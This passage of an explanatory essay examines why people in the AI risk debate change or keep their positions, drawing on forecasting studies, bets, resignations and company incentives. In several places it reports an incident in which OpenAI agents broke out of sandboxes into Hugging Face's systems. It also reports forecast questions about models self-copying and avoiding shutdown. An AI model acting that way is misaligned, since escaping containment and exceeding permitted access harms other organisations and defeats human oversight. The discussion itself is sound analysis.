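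On these figures, Barnett's conclusion depends on how likely extinction is and how much a delay would reduce the risk. He thinks extinction is very unlikely and that delay would barely reduce the risk, because technologies such as aircraft and elevators became safer through use. A commenter pointed out, however, that if society makes technology safe by adapting to it, faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

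Barnett says he still holds the principles of effective altruism, so he frames his change of side as a response to different evidence, with his values unchanged. A member of the movement nevertheless publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" because of his company. Some critics also suspect that he adopted his views to justify the business, but a defender recalls that he and his co-founders held similar views well before they started it.

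Others have become less worried without changing sides. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, by an Anthropic employee, says that research on making language models helpful, honest and harmless had gone better than its author expected. *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a drop from about a 5% chance of doom to about 1%, but still says AI is probably a very serious issue. Some years before ChatGPT, Garfinkel recalled in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that over about three years the people around him had become less gloomy and less inclined to expect sudden progress. He doubted that new evidence fully explained the change.

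### Did surprise move more people than argument?

| Person | Change | Main trigger | Framing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012–2016 | Critic to funder | Experts had no hidden counterarguments | Admitted misreading their silence | Little; gained allies |
| Bengio, 2023 | Unconcerned to alarmed | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The facts changed, and he had been short-sighted | Painful doubts about his own role |
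| Hinton, 2023 | Expected machines to stay weaker than brains; now alarmed | Models' abilities and the advantages of digital systems | The facts changed | Gave up his job at Google |
| Christiano, 2026 | Same side, much shorter timescale | Progress towards automated AI research; recent incidents | The facts changed | A colleague cut ties over his OpenAI role |
| Bregman, 2026 | Trusted sceptics; now fears catastrophe | Mathematical results and forecasting records | Admitted trusting the wrong experts | Some mockery |
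| Constantin, after 2023 | Confident sceptic to undecided | Investment in new kinds of AI | Admitted misjudging the industry | Felt "a little silly" |
| Barnett, after 2023 | Worried about takeover; now wants faster AI | Models' good behaviour and the cost of delay | Same values, different evidence | Accusations of treachery |

More people seem to have changed their minds because of new models than because of arguments. Bengio, Hinton and Bregman all cite AI's new capabilities, and Christiano cites both progress and behaviour. The clearest exceptions are Karnofsky and Constantin, who were both surprised by people, though Karnofsky adds that the success of deep learning made him take agents more seriously.

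By Bengio's account, an argument and a surprise together changed his mind. He had already read the argument that superhuman AI could be dangerous in Russell's book, but he set it aside because such AI seemed so far off, until ChatGPT made it seem closer. ChatGPT had no direct bearing on whether a superhuman system would obey people, and someone who had never met the argument might simply have been delighted by it.

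Surprise can also push people in opposite directions. GPT-4's abilities helped to alarm Bengio, while its good behavior reassured Barnett. A better model gives people reason to worry if they think the main question is when powerful AI will arrive, but it may reassure those who think the main question is whether training works.

The sample probably exaggerates the effect of surprise. The table leaves out people who were convinced when they first heard the argument, because they had never defended the opposite view. The press covered the people in the table largely because ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI. A bigger problem is that some equally well-informed people saw the same models and did not change their minds.

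### People who have not moved

LeCun is the best-known of them. He told Forlini in October 2026 that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini, 2026). He called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded" and dismissed AI companies' warnings as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Marcus thinks such warnings have worked too well as marketing, because investors put in billions more each time.

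Later that month LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that he opposed slowing AI development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule people. He also said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. That exception matters because AI research, which Christiano expects AI to take over, consists largely of mathematics and software.

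LeCun and Christiano also draw opposite lessons from the same events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames the "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. Christiano sees such incidents as a sign that training for reward can produce agents that undermine human control.

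LeCun and Christiano could both be right about what happened. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to complete its task is in a sense following instructions, even though it ignores what its makers wanted. They disagree about what comes next. If engineers can always build a sandbox that agents can't escape, the incidents were ordinary security failures and LeCun has little reason to change his mind. If agents become better at escaping than engineers are at containing them, better sandboxes will only delay the problem.

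## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk argued it out?

In a few cases, researchers have measured how much people on opposing sides changed their views after arguing with each other about AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament whose participants discussed threats to humanity for four months. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), especially about AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

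Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or that nobody had made a strong case for worrying about AI. So the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes this adversarial collaboration.

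### Eight weeks of argument

The study had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, where the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The table shows the probability they gave to an existential catastrophe by 2100.

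| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours worked | 80 | 31 |
| Median credence at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median credence at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group. Estimates moved little, and the opponents' arguments seem to explain little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news, so we can't tell how much the discussions contributed.

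Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey afterwards, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. But Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach, as it apparently did for Bengio.

### How much is a crux worth?

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions about what would happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe to be if the event happened.

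Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts AI risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, these two figures average 25%, as they should, because anyone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried already. One sceptic applied this reasoning during the study and raised their forecast tenfold, because they thought that any change to it in the next seven years would almost certainly be upward.

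To measure what a crux is worth, the researchers asked how much knowing the answer would improve a person's forecast. They scored a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. When someone moves from an old credence q to a new credence p, the expected improvement is:

gain = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

For the concerned participant in the example, the calculation goes like this:

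1. If the event happens, moving from 25% to 6.2% is worth 0.123.
2. If it doesn't, moving from 25% to 29.7% is worth 0.006.
3. Weighting these by their chances gives 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029.
4. A crystal ball that showed whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.562.
5. The crux is therefore worth about 5% as much as the crystal ball.

The typical concerned participant could expect to learn about that much from their own best question. The typical sceptic could expect their best question to provide nearly 10% of what they would learn from knowing the outcome for certain.

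A question can inform both sides without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also calculated how much each question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would report by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The table shows a typical pair's answers, under the study's pseudonyms.

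| | Chance of such a report | Credence in catastrophe now | If there is a report | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would widen to about 30 points if there were a report and narrow to about 19 if there weren't. Combining their two estimates gives about a 22% chance of a report, so they can expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or 5%. Nearly all of that expected narrowing comes from Yael worrying less if there is no report. The median sceptic would react to a report much more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of one.

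These figures are rough. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions, and the researchers calculated the "if it doesn't happen" figures from the other answers. With eleven people in each group, the ranking of many questions could be due to chance.

### Whose change of mind would matter?

Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people want, would halve their estimates. If the researchers did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

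Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations, which match the two kinds of influence that Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in 1955. People may go along with their peers just because they are peers, or they may assume that someone whose judgement they trust changed position after learning something important. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, but they didn't test it.

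A sceptic called Gus gave some support to the second explanation. Asked about the alignment researchers, Gus wrote that "it would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind". Another sceptic doubled a very low forecast just because most other people's were higher, which could fit either explanation. Under both, a convert from a person's own side would probably influence them more than an opponent with the same argument.

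### Which questions have events answered?

Most of the questions are open until 2030, but one appears to be settled already. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a group of famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

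Going by the participants' own forecasts, the proof should hardly change their views of AI risk. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10% respectively. Yet several people in the last section, including Bengio and Bregman, said that AI's new abilities had changed their minds. The forecasters may be different, or, like some of McDiarmid's psychologists, they may have underestimated how much their views would shift.

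Other questions are still open but have early evidence:

- *Testing.* The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the American government would require tests of AI systems before release, and the sceptics gave 10%. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law by 4 December 2026.
- *Efficiency.* Both groups would worry more if the computing power needed for a top benchmark score fell a hundredfold within a month. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which is fast but far short of that.
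- *Alignment researchers.* Two of the five are Paul Christiano, who now expects danger much sooner, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Unless one of them changes course, the other three would all have to halve their estimates.

The questions about dangerous behaviour may be hard to settle even in hindsight. One was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power. Autonomous hacking counted as seeking power. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but LeCun says they were only doing what they had been asked to do. People could therefore disagree about whether the agents acted autonomously and about what counts as disabling them.

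### An evening at Harvard

A single public event seems to have moved people more than eight weeks of argument did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares talk about his book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

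About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table groups them by how much they said they had already heard about the subject and omits one person who had heard nothing.

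| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

None of the self-described experts went up and two went down, too few to show that the event reassured experts. The pattern among the others makes sense in Bayesian terms, because an argument is new evidence only to someone who hasn't already heard it. Most participants in the forecasting study were more like the experts, since the sceptics had already spent months on the subject in the earlier tournament.

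There are several reasons to be cautious about the increase. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and the evening was about his side's case. The audience had chosen to attend and started with a median estimate of about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some people may have raised their answers to match what they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. It also doesn't show that anyone changed sides, because few newcomers would have had a public position to give up.

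### Eleven points of agreement

Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others in April 2025. The same month, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a very different account of AI's future, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who belonged to neither team. They tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they couldn't. Carlini then drafted a joint statement from his conversations with both teams, who rewrote it until it matched their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

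The teams agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. They wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret.

Their shared forecasts covered the years before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do almost everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

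| What both teams thought in November 2025 | How it looked in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | On course |
| AI may still be unreliable at simple everyday tasks in 2029 | Still plausible |
| Until strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | In doubt |
| AI probably won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029 | Already wrong for mathematics |

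The benchmark forecast has done well. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% on the same test, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. But high scores don't yet mean reliable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

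The third forecast looks more doubtful. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that a basic measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. That is one measure from one company, so it doesn't show that AI research as a whole has accelerated as much.

The forecast about discovery proved wrong within about six months, at least in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In November, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". People still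 chose many of the problems and checked the answers. But both teams behind the forecast had expected less from AI than it delivered, and writing together didn't expose the mistake, much as Kahneman and Killingsworth didn't question an assumption they shared.

### Have Kapoor and Narayanan moved?

Kapoor and Narayanan, quoted in the joint essay, said they hadn't discussed self-improving AI much because they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence. But they acknowledged that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this would be more likely if AI did begin to improve itself.

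A year later, they gave the possibility more attention in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and open-ended ones.

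Kapoor and Narayanan have not changed sides, because they still hold the central claim of *AI as Normal Technology*. The distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks explains AI's fast progress in mathematics without contradicting that claim. The distinction could be an after-the-fact excuse, but it can be tested because it implies that AI will keep lagging at open-ended work. Epoch AI's results fit that prediction so far. But METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

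The other team had moved slightly in the opposite direction in 2025. Between April and November, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. Progress in 2026 may have made some of these revisions look premature.

### Which premises divide the camps?

If the camps expect much the same events in the next few years, those events can't do much to settle the argument. In the forecasting study, they agreed about some of the distant future too. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They also gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would do something terrible within a thousand years, such as killing half of humanity or making most people's lives miserable.

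They disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people, robots would take longer to develop than software, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly expect the need for real-world feedback to slow AI down, while *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up once AI can do AI research.

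The groups also disagreed about how likely AI is to develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof, like the one over fluoridation.

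Values seem to matter less. Many of the sceptics found even their own low estimates worrying. One sceptic compared a 1% chance with a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, and wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

People who agree about what will happen may still disagree about what it means. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said they would worry more about a catastrophe, eight said they would worry less, and four said they wouldn't change their estimate. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both camps in the AI risk debate were split on this question.

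## What would make it easier to change position in the AI risk debate?

The forecasters barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, so better arguments alone probably won't change many minds. It may be more useful to reduce what people lose when they do change their minds. An employee of an AI company can lose their job and pay, a commentator can lose a reputation for good judgement, and a researcher can lose the community that reviews and funds their work.

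### The price of leaving an AI company

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had over 150 million views within two days.

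Coxon wasn't known for publicly defending either company, so he doesn't quite count as having changed sides. He says that executives and senior researchers express the same fears in private. If he is right, many employees could join him without changing their beliefs, only what they say and where they work.

Pay gives employees of AI companies a reason not to change position. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Suppose a company grants someone $4 million in shares over four years. If the shares arrived monthly from the start, a person who left after four months would keep about $333,000. With a six-month minimum, that person would get nothing, and so has a reason to put off leaving until month six.

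People who already own shares have a different problem, because a public warning could lower their value. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Anthropic's stock market listing could value the company at $2 trillion. Gerut (2026) describes the founders' stakes in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

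OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public that year, OpenAI said it would release past employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

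In June 2024 Hilton and others signed an open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asking companies to allow criticism and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. The signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, asked OpenAI about its whistleblower protections to find out whether the federal government needed to step in.

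California has since filled part of the gap. Its law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, even if nobody has broken another law. The law would probably not have covered Coxon, since he worked on pretraining and took his warning to the public. Federal protection is patchier, though Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to cover AI workers more broadly.

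Companies can reasonably object to wider protection because their staff know things that rivals and foreign governments would like to know. A leaked training method could even speed up the race that the leaker wants to slow. But this is an argument for controlling technical details, and it doesn't justify stopping people from saying they think the company is reckless.

### Leave or stay?

In October 2026 Bengio published an open letter urging people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted that he had once believed "what I needed to believe" in order to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others are doing the same. He argues that the companies' safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race, partly because their work can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He also offers people an alternative at his nonprofit, LawZero, which needs staff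 and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. This makes his advice more practical, though he also stands to benefit if people take it.

Joe Benton gives a more specific reason in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that politicians won't act on a danger they can't see. So he joined METR, an independent group that tests AI models. He hopes to show that outside checks are possible, which would give companies a reason to invest more in safety.

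The case for staying is at least as detailed. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says that too many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. A cautious company that stays near the front can develop cheap safety methods that others might copy. Similarly, when a worried researcher leaves a job, someone less worried may take it.

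Staff can also shape the systems directly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he believes the existential risks are substantial and supports restraint in developing more capable AI, but thinks this work may be the most useful thing he can do. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

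An insider's warning may also carry more weight. Axios reported that Coxon's post became "vastly more explosive" once it was backed by Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic. But some people dismissed Hubinger's statement as marketing, an accusation that is harder to make against someone who has given up shares.

People working on safety inside and outside AI companies also depend on each other. METR could investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave it access and let it talk to staff. If everyone who cared about safety left, auditors would have fewer people to ask. Benton's choice therefore makes most sense if not everyone copies it.

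Nobody has measured whether a typical safety researcher achieves more inside or outside the leading labs, so neither side has grounds for much confidence. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that Coxon told a Stanford audience in November that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind". He also said that technically minded students had about a year left to contribute at those labs, which Bengio would not tell them.

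Motivated reasoning could affect an employee's decision to stay at an AI company or leave. Someone with valuable shares has a reason to think that staying is good for the world, and someone who gave up shares by leaving has a reason to think that the sacrifice achieved something. Employees could guard against this by writing down now what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model that failed its own safety tests, and giving the note to a friend who will hold them to it. Someone thinking of leaving could do the same with what would persuade them to stay.

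### Three dismissals at OpenAI

People who stay may also find they have misjudged how freely they can speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI also told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

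The three give their own accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company accused her of getting into an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes this happened because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said colleagues were now afraid to speak.

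Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from the investigation. But the dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because nobody who remains knows exactly what the three did wrong. A researcher who doesn't know exactly what is prohibited will probably avoid anything close to it and tell auditors less.

Two measures would help, whichever account is true. OpenAI could publish rules on what staff may share with auditors. When a company dismisses someone who works on safety, an outside reviewer both sides accept could see the evidence in confidence. If the company acted fairly, the reviewer's finding would clear it more convincingly than a statement on social media.

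### Predictions and bets

The difficulty for commentators is that they may never reach a point where they have to reconsider. Predictions with dates attached create one, as *AI 2027* did for its authors. A list of what would change one's mind, like the one Karnofsky published in 2012, can do the same. Most commentators publish neither, and an audience that wants certainty has little reason to demand them.

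Bets are less common still, but a few have led people to concede publicly. After ChatGPT got a D on his economics exam, Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett in January 2023 that no AI would get As on five out of six such exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A that March. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had been crying wolf for decades, but that "GPT-4 is the wolf". He conceded the main point almost six years before the deadline. His concession was about what AI could do, though, and there is little sign that it made him fear extinction.

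Caplan had already made a separate bet on whether AI would end the world. In 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. That is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone with no fear of AI might accept, so the bet tells us little about how likely Yudkowsky thinks that outcome is. The bet also can't embarrass Caplan, because no one would be alive if he lost.

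A forecast by Paul Christiano shows how to get more from a bet. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano said in advance what he would conclude if it happened:

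- His credence that AI would transform the world by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%.
- His credence in a very sudden takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%.
- Yudkowsky would deserve a little more trust. He had thought the event about twice as likely, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard by solving five of the six problems. Neither solved the sixth, and Christiano had separately said that AI was unlikely to solve the hardest problem. The result should therefore have moved him about as far as he said it would. He now expects danger much sooner, but he gives other reasons, so it isn't clear how much this forecast contributed.

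Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have bet on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel as judge. Marcus risks $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The money goes to charity, which should make losing a little easier. The bet tests whether AI is overhyped, but whatever the result, the two men could still disagree as much as before about whether people can control it.

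Some people object to the whole approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, which is a good reason to prefer checkable forecasts of nearer events. Campaigners have a different reason to refuse, since opponents would quote any admission against them. An editor could reduce that risk by asking several commentators from different factions the same questions at once, so that nobody has to go first, and reprinting their answers when the forecast dates arrive.

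### Present harms and future catastrophe

Researchers who study AI's dangers have long formed two communities. People in AI ethics mostly study existing harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, while people in AI safety mostly study how advanced systems might cause a catastrophe. Someone could worry about both, but the two communities have different conferences, funders and heroes.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the divide in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. The 80% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because if 70% of researchers belonged to one community and everyone chose partners at random, 58% of pairs would still come from the same side. The concentration of links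 in so few papers matters more, because a researcher who becomes interested in the other community's problems will find few people who can introduce them to its members.

The climate researcher Seth Baum, who also studies AI risk, proposed a reconciliation in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018). He called the two groups presentists and futurists, and argued that they should stop competing for attention. In his view the more important divide was between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who belong to the second group could work on three things together:

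1. They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work.
2. They could do technical research that would make any AI system more beneficial, whether it was simple or advanced.
3. They could support policies that improve the effects of both current and future AI.

Baum added that emphasising current AI would often work best, because more researchers and officials were interested in it. Futurists could accept that as a tactic, but presentists might wonder whether futurists were raising concerns about current AI only to draw attention to future AI.

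In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two communities cooperate without first resolving their disagreement. They drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For instance, people can agree to protect an endangered species without agreeing on why it matters. Stix and Maas suggested that both communities could work together in this way to protect public debate from manipulation by AI. One side might care about today's elections, and the other about whether society will be able to think clearly when more dangerous systems arrive.

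However, these agreements tend to break down over details. Both communities might support independent audits, then disagree about whether auditors with limited time should test for racial bias or for autonomous hacking. Such agreements also don't require anyone to change position, though they help potential converts indirectly by giving them colleagues on both sides. A shared project creates some of the middle ground that Martin found missing from polarised disputes.

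Many in AI ethics would object that cooperation lends respectability to a distraction from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in 2025, in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about the public's attention, but it doesn't show how money and legislators' time are divided, which many of the critics care about.

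Safety advocates can also put off possible allies. According to Grayson, Coxon told his Stanford audience that most of the public opposed AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change. A remark like that is unlikely to draw in someone who has spent years working on data centres' emissions.

### A shared report

The largest joint project so far is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and around a hundred experts contributed to each full edition. It covers discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control. It makes no policy recommendations, so contributors can agree on the evidence without endorsing a set of policies.

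The report also sets out where experts disagree. The 2025 edition said that some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A researcher can therefore move between these views without leaving the project, and each yearly edition is a natural time to do so. Before the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

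Nobody seems to have measured whether anyone's view has changed. The organisers could ask contributors for anonymous estimates at the start and end of each edition and publish the changes in both directions. They might also consider appointing a second chair with a different outlook. Bengio has now told people to leave AI companies, and readers who disagree with him about that may trust the report less, however fairly he runs it.

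### Do lessons from older disputes apply?

AI differs from the older disputes in ways that make some of their lessons less useful.

The stakes are higher on both sides. People who fear extinction think that giving in to the other side could kill everyone, while Barnett thinks that delay itself would cause a vast number of deaths. Someone who believes either may find it harder to treat changing position as a private matter of keeping an open mind.

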